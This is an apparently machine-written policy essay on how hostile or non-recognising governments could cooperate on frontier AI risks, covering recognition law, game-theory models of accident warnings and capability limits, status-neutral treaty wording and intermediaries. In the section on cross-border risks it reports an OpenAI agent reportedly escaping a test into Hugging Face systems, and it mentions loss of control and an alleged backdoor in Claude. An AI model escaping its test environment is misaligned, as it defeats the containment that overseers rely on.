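# Building AI risk cooperation between governments that deny each other's legitimacy

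## Recognition, distrust and shared AI risks

Some governments refuse to recognise one another, and others have diplomatic relations but distrust each other, yet both kinds share dangers with their adversaries. Epidemics, air traffic, incidents at sea and nuclear material have all pushed hostile governments into practical safety arrangements, usually with wording that let each side deny having conceded anything. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises the same problem. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are rivals, and an AI accident or crime that starts in one country can do damage in another. How far the older arrangements can serve for AI depends first on exactly what two governments deny each other.

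### Recognition and diplomatic relations

Recognition is a government's deliberate decision to treat another entity as a state, or another body as a state's lawful government. Recognising a state means accepting a territory as an equal member of the society of states, while recognising a government means accepting that a particular body speaks for a state, whose existence may not be in doubt. China illustrates the difference. When Washington and Beijing opened relations in 1979, the United States recognised the government of the People's Republic as the "sole legal Government of China" and kept only "unofficial relations" with the people of Taiwan. Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University, reproduces a Chinese government statement that quotes this passage back to Washington.

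Lawyers have criteria for statehood, but recognising a state is a political decision. *Engagement without recognition* (Ker-Lindsay, 2015) gives the example of the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, which declared independence in 1983. The UN Security Council called on all states not to recognise it, but Turkey does, and nobody can annul that recognition.

Diplomatic relations, unlike recognition, involve the exchange of official missions. Two states can recognise each other without having diplomatic relations, and many deal with each other in a third capital or at the United Nations. Ker-Lindsay observes that governments increasingly conflate the two, since an offer to open an embassy usually implies recognition, and that this leads outsiders to read meaning into lesser contacts too. New Zealand added to the confusion in 2008, when its prime minister, Helen Clark, said that it would "neither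 recognize nor not recognize" Kosovo. It sent a formal letter of recognition the following year.

A pair of governments can therefore stand in one of three conditions.

Iran does not formally recognise Israel, according to i24NEWS's *Russia facilitates de-escalation talks between Iran, Israel*. Israel once had a diplomatic mission in Tehran, and relations were friendly until 1978, according to USIP's *History of Iran-Israel Tensions*. The 1979 revolution ended those relations. China and Taiwan dispute whether they are two states at all. In October 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning repeated that both belong to one China, according to *Chinese foreign ministry slams Taiwan leader's separatist rhetoric* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The two Koreas have both been UN members since 1991, but neither grants the other ordinary recognition.

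Governments can cut diplomatic relations and still recognize each other as states. The United States broke relations with Iran after students took US embassy staff hostage in 1979, but it never stopped treating Iran as a state. Switzerland has been the US protecting power in Iran (the state that formally looks after another's interests where it has no embassy) since 21 May 1980, according to the Swiss Embassy in Tehran's *Foreign Interests Section* page. The same is true of Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine cut relations on the day of the full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Russia has since disputed the legitimacy of Ukraine's government without withdrawing its recognition of the state.

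The United States and China recognise each other and have had embassies in each other's capitals since 1979, but they distrust each other deeply. Xiao (2026), who works at a Beijing university centre, writes from a Chinese perspective in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* but lists complaints from both sides. American officials floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies amid a dispute over whether those companies had copied the abilities of American models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally.

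Xinhua's *Mainland says Taiwan's DPP shifts blame for halt of cross-Strait dialogue* (2026) and *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off* (2026) describe the present state of the two Asian pairs without recognition. For the wars, the latest accounts are Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026) and Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026).

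| Pair | Condition | Position in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China | Full relations, deep distrust | Leaders agreed in May to restart official talks on AI; disputes over sanctions and technology continue | Xiao |
| China–Taiwan | No recognition | Official dialogue still suspended in September; Beijing demands acceptance of one China first | Xinhua |
| North–South Korea | No mutual recognition | The South's president said in June that every channel was dead, emergency hotlines included | Xinhua |
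| US–Iran | Recognition, no relations | April ceasefire and June memorandum, then deadlock over the Strait of Hormuz; Qatar and Pakistan mediate | Naharnet |
| Iran–Israel | Iran refuses recognition | Israel and the US attacked Iran in February; accusations continued in late November | Naharnet |
| Russia–Ukraine | Recognition, relations cut | Still at war; talks on 10–11 November brought no breakthrough, and the next round has no date | Fenbert |

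Formal status is a poor guide to how much two governments talk. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi with American brokers while missile strikes continued, and a Ukrainian delegate thought a deal possible within weeks, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026). Taiwan's residents made about 2.85 million visits to the mainland in the first half of 2026, in a year without official dialogue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Iran and Israel exchanged messages through Russia in late December 2025, but this did not prevent war two months later. The United States and China had embassies, trade and summits, but held no official conversation on AI for two years after May 2024.

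### Why governments refuse contact

Talking to a government can confer status on it. In May 2014 Joe Biden, then US vice-president, crossed the dividing line in Cyprus to meet the Turkish Cypriot leader. The American embassy had said beforehand that the visit would not upgrade the breakaway state, and Biden said on arrival that it would not amount to recognition, but many Greek Cypriots were still furious. Eight years earlier, the president of Cyprus had refused to receive Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, because Straw had met another Turkish Cypriot leader in the north's presidential palace. Ker-Lindsay describes both meetings and still concludes that outsiders have wide latitude and can go as far as treating a contested state (a territory that governs itself but whose statehood many governments reject) as a state in all but name. But Ker-Lindsay sets aside the position of the government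 from which the territory broke away as a different problem, so the conclusion is reassuring about American dealings with Taiwan but much less useful for understanding Beijing's.

Beijing uses contact as a reward. It severed high-level contact with Taiwan's government in 2016 and has refused to speak with President Lai Ching-te since his 2024 election, DW reports. Yet in April 2026 Xi Jinping received Cheng Li-wun, who leads Taiwan's main opposition party, the Kuomintang. Both sides presented the meeting as a "family matter" rather than diplomacy, according to RSIS's *Family Matters*, and it produced no agreements. A month later the party's vice-chairman assured Wang Huning, who runs Taiwan policy in Beijing, that the two sides do not deal with each other as separate states, according to Zhang's *Cross-strait ties are ‘not state-to-state’* (2026). Beijing grants meetings to those who accept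 this position, and on that logic a technical meeting on AI with Lai's government would give away something Beijing has withheld for ten years.

Governments also fear that asking for talks, or agreeing to them early, will look like weakness. On 10 November 2026 Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said that no negotiations with Washington were under way, and Al-Monitor's *Iran's top security official says no talks underway with US* (2026) adds that Iran had set seven conditions for resuming them. That autumn Qatar handed Rezaei a letter from the US vice-president about restarting talks, according to Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026), citing the American outlet Axios. Most likely, Tehran wanted the message but did not want to be seen negotiating before Washington had met its terms.

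Allies and voters can also make it harder for governments to engage with an adversary. Iran International's *Netanyahu pressing Trump to strike Iran immediately after midterms* (2026) reports that Israel's prime minister pressed Donald Trump to strike Iran right after the November midterm elections, when Trump preferred to let negotiations run. In South Korea, President Lee Jae Myung said in June that hostile feeling remained strong despite the government's conciliatory policy. Lee kept to that policy, and The Korea Times' *Lee vows efforts to help swiftly resume US-N. Korea dialogue* (2026) reports that he hopes to work with the North on public health and disaster response. Swissinfo describes growing criticism of Switzerland's role as a go-between in Iran. The pressure is not always against contact, however. Xinhua counts anger over the Iran war and its effect on fuel prices among the reasons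 for the Republicans' midterm losses.

### Which AI risks cross borders

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contains the most widely shared list of frontier AI risks. Governments commissioned this review of the science after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and its advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies. The panel's published list names China, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine but not the United States, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Taiwan, so one member of nearly every pair in the table is missing.

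Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three groups. *Misuse* (their term is "malicious use") covers AI-made scams and blackmail, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. *Malfunction* covers unreliable output and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *Systemic* risks come from wide deployment across society and cover lost jobs, weaker critical thinking, and dependence on AI companions. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic" differently, for models that pose a risk of large-scale harm.

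Misuse is the AI risk that most plainly crosses borders, since pathogens and malicious code can spread between countries. Xiao thinks it offers the clearest opening for cooperation between the United States and China, but only where the culprits are terrorists or criminals. That restriction matters because Bengio and colleagues also find state-associated attackers using AI, and no government will help an adversary stop hackers who work for that government.

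Malfunctions differ in how far their harm can spread. A chatbot that invents a legal citation harms its user and perhaps a court, while an autonomous system loose on a network can go anywhere the network goes. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the abilities for loss of control. According to Xiao, writing in September 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and defenders contained it with help from an open model by the Chinese company Z.ai. Because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, the episode is weak evidence of harm crossing borders, but it is better evidence that a remedy may come from a rival country.

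Malfunctions can also cause harm abroad if they are misinterpreted. Xiao points out that a false alarm or an unintended cyber action can look like a deliberate attack, and that a distrustful government may have little time to tell the difference. Retaliation can then do far more damage than the malfunction itself.

Systemic risks are mostly domestic. Washington and Beijing both worry about AI's effects on children and jobs, and Xiao expects these to be the easiest subjects for a show of goodwill. That is probably right, but a government can protect its own children from chatbots without any promise from abroad, so agreement on these subjects would be little evidence that the two can cooperate on anything harder.

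Even governments on good terms share little information about accidents. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Their assessment excludes military AI, where misreading an accident would be most dangerous.

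### A promise to warn and a promise to hold back

Two governments could promise to warn each other of AI accidents, or to limit what they develop. A small game theory example shows why the promise to warn is far easier to keep. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose that governments A and B will each have one AI accident this year that spills over the border. If A stays silent about its accident, there is a 20% chance that B mistakes it for an attack and retaliates, in which case A loses 50 points. A's expected loss is therefore 10 points. A prompt warning cuts the chance to 4% and the expected loss to 2 points, but A loses another 3 points through embarrassment and exposed secrets, for a total of 5. The warning also saves B 4 points, because B can disconnect its systems in time. The same figures apply in reverse to B's accident. Each cell gives A's result,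 then B's.

| | B warns | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A warns** | −5, −5 | −9, −10 |
| **A stays silent** | −10, −9 | −14, −14 |

A is 5 points better off if it warns B, whatever B does, so it would warn B even without an agreement and even if it were sure that B would not warn it in return.

This holds only while what A loses by warning (3) is smaller than the expected loss the warning removes (8), or *c* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*, where *c* is the loss from warning, *p* and *q* are the chances of retaliation without and with a warning, and *L* is the loss from retaliation. Distrust raises *q*. If B suspects a trick, so that the warning lowers the chance of retaliation only to 15%, A saves 2.5 points but loses 3, and does better to stay silent. The same is true if nobody could trace the accident to A, or if the warning would reveal a secret weapons programme. The promise is therefore largely,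 but not entirely, self-enforcing. It needs diplomacy to provide a believable way to deliver the message that keeps *c* low, and inspectors would add little.

Now suppose A and B promise not to train models beyond an agreed level of capability until both have tested them. If both keep the promise, each gets 3 points from the lower risk. If both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that government takes the lead and gets 4, and the other gets 0.

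| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A breaks it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does better by cheating whatever B does (4 rather than 3 if B cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if B cheats), and the same is true for B. So both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The temptation to cheat is real. Bengio and colleagues note that the pace of development can make speed a higher priority than risk management, and Xiao writes that Washington increasingly treats China's frontier AI as a strategic threat.

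The payoff of 4 for cheating is debatable. If both governments came to believe that racing ahead alone was itself dangerous, it might fall to 2, and each would then prefer to keep the limit as long as the other did. Even then, with these numbers, A should keep the limit only if it thinks B is more likely than not to be keeping it, and two governments in deep distrust may not reach that level of confidence without some way to check.

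In the original table, suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, and the cheat then loses *F* points through sanctions, lost trade or lost cooperation. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once *d* × *F* exceeds 1. If *F* is 5, inspectors need to catch more than one breach in five. If *F* is 2, they need to catch more than half. If *F* is 1 or less, no inspection is good enough. The United States and China trade enough that each has something to take away from the other. The two Koreas have already cut every line between them, so they have almost nothing left to withdraw. Their governments do not answer each other's hotline, yet a limit between them would need near-perfect inspection.

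## Wording agreements so that neither side recognises the other

Two governments need a written agreement to promise each other warnings of AI accidents, and its names, titles and signatures can imply recognition. This gives a government that denies the other's status another reason not to warn. In the earlier example, government A gained 8 points by warning B and lost 3, so A would stay silent if the notice also conceded status worth more than 5 points. Diplomats reduce this loss with status-neutral wording, which a government can sign and apply without implying anything about recognition.

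### Recognition depends on intention

Status-neutral wording relies on the legal rule that recognition is, as Hersch Lauterpacht wrote in *Recognition in International Law* (1947), "primarily and essentially a matter of intention". Lauterpacht, a Cambridge professor who later became a judge at the International Court of Justice, thought it especially wrong to infer recognition from the conduct of a government that had persistently refused to grant it.

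John F. Kennedy applied the rule that a government can sign the same agreement as another without recognising it at a news conference on 1 August 1963, four days before the signing of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. East Germany was expected to join, and the United States did not recognise it. Kennedy pointed out that the United States had already signed an agreement on Laos with communist China without recognising its government, and said, "We do not intend to recognize the East German regime". According to The Press's *Kennedy Sees Chinese Threat* (1963), the Russians had replied in the negotiations that there was one government they did not wish to recognise either, most likely the one on Taiwan.

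Ker-Lindsay concludes that "there cannot be accidental recognition". But some acts, such as appointing an ambassador, amount to recognition whatever a government says about them. Ker-Lindsay adds that a government could signal recognition merely by using a Kosovar leader's full state title at the head of a letter, whatever the letter was about. This is a problem for AI warnings, which officials may have to send in a hurry. If a duty officer uses the wrong title, a disclaimer would probably fix the mistake legally, but the other side could still publish the letter, so it is safer to agree the form of address in advance.

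### Texts that the two sides never sign together

A depositary is the government or organisation that keeps a treaty's original text, receives signatures and ratifications, and notifies the other parties of them. Article III of the test ban treaty, reprinted in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, made the treaty "open to all States for signature" and named the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States as depositaries. A government could therefore sign in the capital of a depositary that recognised it, without dealing with the others.

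Schwelb (1964), in *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law*, counted 105 signatories besides the original three, of which 80 signed in all three capitals. Thirteen signed only in Washington, including the Chinese government on Taiwan, and East Germany signed only in Moscow. Britain refused to accept East Germany's entry on a list of signatories sent by the Soviet Union because it did not recognise East Germany as a sovereign state, according to The Press' *Test-Ban Signing* (1963). Three days later, West Germany signed in all three capitals and declared that it still refused to recognise East Germany, as N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *W. Germany Signs Pact* reported. Guatemala's declaration, in the United Nations treaty series, went further, stating that signing or applying the treaty would not imply recognition of any territory or government, or the resumption of diplomatic relations.

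The Americans had first tried a neutral term. In 1960, in talks on a more ambitious test ban, they proposed opening membership to any other "state or authority". The Soviet Union called this reactionary, and in 1961 the United States and Britain dropped "authority", reasoning that "state" alone need not imply recognition. Schwelb does not explain the Soviet objection further, but the Soviets probably objected because a separate word for unrecognised governments would have marked East Germany as one. Even a neutral term can offend, so "authorities" may not suit both Beijing and Taipei.

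Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, told the Senate that Washington could refuse East Germany's signature and East Germany would still have committed itself to the ban. Georg Schwarzenberger, a London law professor whom Schwelb quotes, objected that the depositaries "cannot have it both ways". Either East Germany was not a state for the purposes of the treaty and owed nothing under it, or the treaty bound it and Washington was treating it as a subject of international law. His logic is sound, but Washington conceded less than it seems, because rebel armies also have duties under international law without being regarded as states. The United States has taken the same approach to Taiwan for decades. It switched recognition to Beijing in 1979, yet its depositary note, which the United Nations reproduces, records that the authorities on Taiwan promise to abide by the treaty and that Washington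 regards them as bound.

Two governments can also avoid a common text by making parallel announcements. In August 1955 the United States and the People's Republic of China, which Washington did not recognise, began ambassadorial talks in Geneva about the return of civilians. China was holding Americans in prison. The United States had barred some Chinese students from leaving during the Korean War but, by its own account, had lifted those orders before the talks began. The announcement came on 10 September, after 14 meetings. The CIA's *Agreed Announcement of the Ambassadors of the United States of America* (1955) states that the ambassadors "have agreed to announce measures which their respective governments have adopted". In one half, the American ambassador "has informed" the Chinese ambassador that Chinese in the United States who wish to return to the People's Republic are entitled to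 do so. In the other, the Chinese ambassador tells the American the same about Americans in China. Both halves have the same three numbered points, except that India would help Chinese who met obstruction and Britain would help Americans. Each government described its own policy without promising the other anything.

Small changes of wording mattered. The American draft in the State Department's *Telegram 463 from Geneva* referred to "Chinese nationals" who wished to return to the "China mainland". The final text has "Chinese in the United States" and "the People's Republic of China", so each side seems to have gained one change. *Negotiating the Return of Civilians* (Xia 2021) uses Chinese cables to show why "nationals" was sensitive. On 10 August Beijing's foreign ministry told its negotiators that it would be "equal to the recognition of the PRC" if Washington listed the Chinese nationals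 in the United States and let India look after them.

Washington briefed journalists that the announcement was not an agreement. The State Department's *Telegram Unnumbered to Hagerty in Denver* described it as "parallel unilateral statements", denied any agreement, "governmental or otherwise", and said that India would not be China's protecting power. An earlier version, *Telegram 694 to Geneva*, acknowledged one agreement, to make the two announcements. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still describes the outcome as an agreement.

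Beijing went on holding some of the 19 imprisoned Americans covered by the announcement. Xia finds that it had refused to set a date for releases, which it saw as a matter of sovereignty, and that its leaders feared losing a bargaining chip if they freed everyone. More than a year later the American side complained, in the State Department's *Telegram 571 from Geneva*, that Beijing had refused to let the British chargé d'affaires even investigate one prisoner's case, saying this exceeded Britain's role. The chargé could cite only the announcement's text, which Washington had told the press was not an agreement. Beijing might have gone back on a treaty too, given what it wanted from the prisoners, but the announcement's form made it easy to go back on what had been promised.

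Algeria issued the Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981 as its own declarations because Iran would not negotiate directly with the United States over the 52 Americans it was holding hostage, although recognition was not in dispute. The Algerian government announced that, "on the basis of formal adherences received from Iran and the United States", the two had made "interdependent commitments". Iran would free the hostages, and the United States would return frozen Iranian assets. Much of the money went into an escrow account at the Bank of England, which could release it once Algeria had certified that the hostages had left Iran safely, so neither side had to act first and trust the other to follow. A second Algerian declaration created a tribunal in The Hague that has since dealt with thousands of claims between the two countries and their citizens.

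Israel and Lebanon settled their maritime boundary in October 2022 by each writing to the United States. Lebanon does not recognise Israel, and the two had formally been at war since 1948. Washington sent both governments the same terms. Lebanon's president and Israel's prime minister each signed a letter of acceptance at home, and the boundary took effect when Washington notified both that it had the two letters. The terms include a "permanent and equitable resolution" of the dispute. The company drilling on the Lebanese side would pay Israel for its share of a gas field that crosses the line, under a separate arrangement to which Lebanon is not a party. The United States facilitates talks on any disagreement about the text. Russia and Ukraine had used a similar method that July, when each signed its own copy of the Black Sea grain deal with Turkey and the United Nations.

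Despite the letters, Israel's prime minister, Yair Lapid, announced that an enemy state had recognised Israel in writing. Lebanon's president, Michel Aoun, called the deal technical work without political consequences. Under Lauterpacht's rule Aoun was right, because Lebanon's intention determines whether it recognised Israel.

### One text with the disagreement left in

Sometimes both sides want a single document, usually because they want to be seen to have one. The United States still recognised the government in Taipei as China's when it issued the Shanghai Communiqué with the People's Republic in February 1972, at the end of Richard Nixon's visit. The two governments put their disagreements into separate paragraphs of the same text. According to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's negotiator, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had rejected an American draft that smoothed over the differences and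 proposed that each side state its own view. "The Chinese side" claims Taiwan as a province of China. "The U.S. side" acknowledges that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait "maintain there is but one China" and does not challenge that position. Other paragraphs, such as those on reducing the danger of military conflict and developing trade, are joint statements.

An agreement can also state outright that one party does not recognise the other. The agreement that the United States and the Taliban signed in Doha on 29 February 2020 calls the Taliban by the name they use, the Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan, and adds each time "which is not recognized by the United States as a state". The words appear even in the clause where the Taliban promise not to issue visas or passports to people who threaten the United States, although issuing these is normally a state's job. The disclaimer also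 left part of the dispute unaddressed, because the Taliban claimed to be the lawful government of Afghanistan, whose statehood was never in doubt. The disclaimer protected Washington's legal position but did little for the government in Kabul. The United States and its enemy, the Taliban, had agreed without Kabul's signature to the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners whom Kabul held, and Kabul at first refused to free them.

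An asterisk and a footnote allowed Serbia to attend regional meetings with Kosovo. Serbia regards Kosovo, which declared independence in 2008, as its own province, and for some years governments that did not recognise Kosovo had trouble attending meetings with it. Ker-Lindsay describes a 2011 summit in Poland that Serbia, Romania and Slovakia said they would boycott. The Romanian and Slovak presidents came after assurances that there would be no flags and no joint communiqué to sign. In February 2012, in EU-brokered talks, Serbia and Kosovo agreed that the name would appear at regional meetings as "Kosovo*", with a footnote. Under the footnote, the name is "without prejudice to positions on status". The footnote also cites UN Security Council Resolution 1244, which Serbia likes because it reaffirms the territorial integrity of the old Yugoslavia, and the opinion in which the International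 Court of Justice found that Kosovo's declaration had not broken international law. In October 2014, Kosovo's foreign minister took part in a meeting in Belgrade.

In the preamble to the Basic Treaty of December 1972, East and West Germany stated that the treaty was without prejudice to their different views on fundamental questions, "including the national question". West Germany held that there was still one German nation entitled to a single state, and East Germany disagreed. They exchanged "permanent missions" instead of embassies. The East German mission in Bonn dealt with the chancellor's office, because West Germany would not treat East Germany as a foreign country, while the West German mission in East Berlin dealt with the foreign ministry. Each government could therefore follow its own view in its own capital. The treaty's practical articles did not depend on either view, and within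 a year the two governments had agreed principles for containing damage along their border.

### One AI clause in three forms

Suppose that A claims B's territory, and that both want the promise to warn. The duty is the same in all three of these invented drafts. The first is a pair of parallel announcements:

A's half of the agreement reads, "The competent authorities in A's capital have informed the competent authorities in B's capital that they have adopted the following measure. Within 24 hours of learning that an AI system operating from areas under their control has caused, or is about to cause, serious harm in areas under the other side's control, they will send a notice to the contact point listed in the annex." B's half is the same, with the names exchanged.

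The second is a letter that each government sends separately to a third government, C:

> We will send you a notice within 24 hours of learning that an AI system operating from areas under our control has caused, or is about to cause, serious harm outside them. You may pass the notice to any government that has given you the same undertaking.

The third is a joint text that preserves the disagreement and adds a disclaimer:

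> Without prejudice to their different views on status, the two sides agree as follows. Each side will notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system operating from areas under its control has caused, or is about to cause, serious harm in areas under the other's control. Nothing in this text or in any notice sent under it, including the form of address, implies recognition.

The phrase "areas under their control" is close to the wording of the test ban treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions at any place under a party's "jurisdiction or control". This wording lets the parties agree without saying whose territory a place is.

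The drafts differ in what happens when A has an accident and does not disclose it. Under the parallel announcements, A has broken no promise to B and can say that its policy has changed, much as Beijing reinterpreted its half in 1955. Under the letters, A has broken a promise to C, whose goodwill it may value more than B's. The joint text makes the breach clearest, because A has broken a promise directly to B, but it requires A to put its name on the same page as B's.

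A warning helps B only if it arrives in time for B to disconnect its systems, and C's officials have to receive, read and forward each notice first. The letters are therefore a poor choice for fast-moving cyber incidents and a better one for slower dangers, such as the theft of a model. Using C as the go-between also means that C learns about every accident. Two governments with embassies in each other's capitals can sign an ordinary joint text instead, although American and Chinese officials use different names for their AI dialogue.

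### The claimant's problem

Ker-Lindsay finds that governments have wide latitude when they have no claim to the territory, so they have much less need for careful wording. In March 2013 the Greek foreign minister received his Kosovar counterpart in Athens, and the press release used the visitor's full title while insisting that Greece did not recognise Kosovo. Ker-Lindsay thinks this may be as far as a government can go without recognising the other. Foreign officials mostly avoid meeting a contested state's ministers about subjects that belong to the government it broke away from, so they do not usually meet Northern Cyprus's agriculture minister. They do meet its officials about organised crime and terrorism, sometimes regularly. Criminal misuse of AI seems to fit that exception, and an AI accident might too if the two sides treated it as a security matter.

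Conferences are harder to hold without implying recognition, because a bilateral meeting can pass as support for a peace process, but a seat at a gathering of states suggests that its occupant is a state. A government willing to discuss AI incidents with Taiwanese engineers might hesitate to sit beside a Taiwanese minister at an AI summit.

The government that claims the territory, which Ker-Lindsay calls the parent state, does not automatically have this latitude. Parent states have often taken many years to formally recognise a breakaway territory, so other governments have tended to decide whether to recognise it based on the parent state's behaviour rather than its statements. The intention rule therefore gives weaker protection in the cases where governments most want it. If Beijing sent AI warnings to Lai Ching-te's government with a perfect disclaimer, its lawyers could still worry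 that other governments would take the practice as a sign that it had given up its claim.

Serbia shows that a parent state can work with a breakaway government without recognising it. It deals with Kosovo's leaders as officials of the "Provisional Institutions of Self-Government", bodies created under the UN administration that Kosovo regards as obsolete. It also agreed that Kosovo could take part in regional forums with an asterisk after its name, linked to a footnote saying that the name does not prejudge Kosovo's status. But Serbia became an official candidate for EU membership a week after that agreement, and nobody can offer Beijing a reward on that scale.

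### Ambiguity and its costs

Vague wording can postpone a dispute without settling it, as the English and Chinese texts on Taiwan show. In the Shanghai Communiqué, the United States "acknowledges" what Chinese on both sides of the strait believe, and the Chinese version uses *renshi dao*, roughly "is aware". The 1979 communiqué that opened diplomatic relations again uses "acknowledges" in English, this time of the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, but the Chinese text uses *chengren*, the ordinary verb for recognising a government. After senators noticed the difference, Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told them that Washington regarded the English text as binding. Beijing still argues that the United States accepted its claim, while Washington says that it only took note of it.

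This ambiguity has lasted 47 years, and the United States and China have traded and kept embassies throughout, so it has hardly failed. The 1955 announcement did worse because the duty itself was vague. China was to let Americans leave "expeditiously", but the announcement set no date and named nobody to decide what the word meant. An AI clause can be as vague as the parties like about their status, but it should be exact about deadlines, contact points and what counts as serious harm.

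Translation needs the same care. In Chinese, "incident" could become *shijian*, an event of any kind, or *shigu*, an accident. If the agreement used *shigu*, a government might say that it had no duty to report a criminal's deliberate use of an AI system to attack a hospital abroad.

### Whether small courtesies add up to status

The claimant also fears that each harmless courtesy will make the next one easier to demand. In 2006 the Cypriot government objected to the building where Jack Straw planned to meet the Turkish Cypriot leader, Mehmet Ali Talat. It said Straw should not meet Talat in premises with the "trappings of state" or depart from the practice of previous years. The British Foreign Office replied that the meeting would take place at the "office of the Turkish Cypriot leader", which was the same building. This wording satisfied the intention rule but not the Cypriot government.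 British members of parliament who visited in 2009 met the north's prime minister at his party's headquarters, so the complaint may have had some effect.

In *Bureaucracy and the everyday practices of contested state diplomacy*, Wille (2023) draws on interviews with politicians, diplomats and others involved in Kosovo's foreign policy to argue that routine administrative work, such as writing diplomatic notes, helps a contested state look and act like a state. In 2004, while the UN still ran the territory, Kosovo's leaders set up an Office for Coordination of International Cooperation and Regional Dialogue. A former adviser to the prime minister told Wille that the unwieldy name was meant to prevent obstruction from Russia and Serbia. The office's first director described it as the skeleton of a future foreign ministry, and after independence the ministry recruited its first career officials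 there. Given this history, a Chinese official would have reason to be suspicious of a Taiwanese "AI incident contact point", however technical its title.

Kosovo had powerful supporters, and the governments that recognised it chose to do so openly. Northern Cyprus has had decades of meetings, liaison offices and careful titles, yet only Turkey recognises it. Such courtesies may help a contested state to function, but there is little sign that they bring recognition from governments that have not already chosen to give it.

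## Intermediaries and secret talks

Status-neutral wording lets two hostile governments write to each other, but someone still has to carry the text and find out what the other side would accept. An American envoy spent months taking drafts between Israel and Lebanon before either wrote its letter in 2022. Governments without embassies in each other's capitals can communicate in many ways, but most are fairly public. They use secret talks to learn the other side's terms without anyone noticing that they asked.

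### Ways to communicate without embassies

The standard survey is *Talking to the Enemy* (1994), by the diplomacy scholar G. R. Berridge. It covers intermediaries (third governments or bodies that carry messages or host talks), disguised embassies, special envoys and meetings at funerals.

A protecting power, as Switzerland is for the United States in Iran, helps the absent country's citizens and passes messages between the two governments. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad. According to later press accounts, Washington sent a note over the Swiss embassy's encrypted line, and the Swiss ambassador took it to Iran's foreign ministry. Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq and sent word through the Swiss that this was its whole response, and neither government went further.

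This channel can work without an embassy in Tehran. Two days into the 2026 war with Iran, Al-Monitor's *U.S.-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says* (2026) quoted the Swiss saying it "operates in both directions". Switzerland closed its Tehran embassy on 11 March, and the last six staff left by land. Its foreign ministry, the FDFA (2026), said it could do this work from anywhere and would keep the line open. Four staff returned in April to prepare the reopening, according to the Swiss government's *Swiss embassy in Tehran to gradually reopen* (2026).

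An interests section goes further, because the absent country's own diplomats work under the protecting power's flag. The practice spread after 1965, when several African states broke relations with Britain over Rhodesia. From 1977, American diplomats worked in the old American embassy in Havana as a section of the Swiss embassy, and Cuba had a similar section in Washington. Pakistan's embassy in Washington houses an Iranian section, but the United States has no staff of its own in Tehran. The American Institute in Taiwan is a variant without a protecting power. It is legally a private non-profit corporation, but it does most of what an embassy does.

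Besides third capitals, governments can meet at the United Nations, whose agreement with the United States requires Washington to admit delegations from governments it shuns. American and Iranian officials talked there in September 2026, Naharnet reports. Funerals also let leaders travel to the same place without having to explain why. In September 1969, six months after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, attended Ho Chi Minh's funeral in Hanoi and stopped in Beijing on the way home. He and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, talked at the airport for several hours and agreed to resume border negotiations.

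Special envoys are the most flexible method and the easiest to hide. When envoys with authority to speak for their governments hold secret talks outside normal diplomatic channels, the talks are called a backchannel. Pruitt (2008), a psychologist who studied negotiation, notes that a backchannel gives each side political cover, requires no formal recognition, and allows contact with an adversary that has not met public preconditions such as a ceasefire. Typically, each side first checks that the other's envoy has authority. The two sides then make offers they can deny, agree on the outline of a bargain, and hand it over to formal talks.

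### From Warsaw to Beijing, 1955–1971

American and Chinese ambassadors kept meeting after their 1955 announcement on civilians, first in Geneva and from 1958 in Warsaw. By February 1970 they had met 136 times without reaching another agreement, but the meetings were of some use in June 1962, when Beijing feared that the government on Taiwan was about to invade the mainland with American help. The American ambassador, John Moors Cabot, told the Chinese ambassador, Wang Bingnan, that Washington would not support an attack, and the fear subsided.

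Warsaw was a poor place to change policy. The delegations mostly read out prepared statements, and the Polish government, which supplied the meeting place, was presumably listening. The State Department also showed its plans to many officials and wanted to brief allies. When Richard Nixon decided to approach Beijing, the ambassador in Warsaw, Walter Stoessel, had to run after Chinese diplomats leaving a Yugoslav fashion show to tell them. Formal meetings resumed in January 1970, and in February the Chinese side said it would receive an American envoy in Beijing. In May it cancelled the next meeting because American troops had entered Cambodia.

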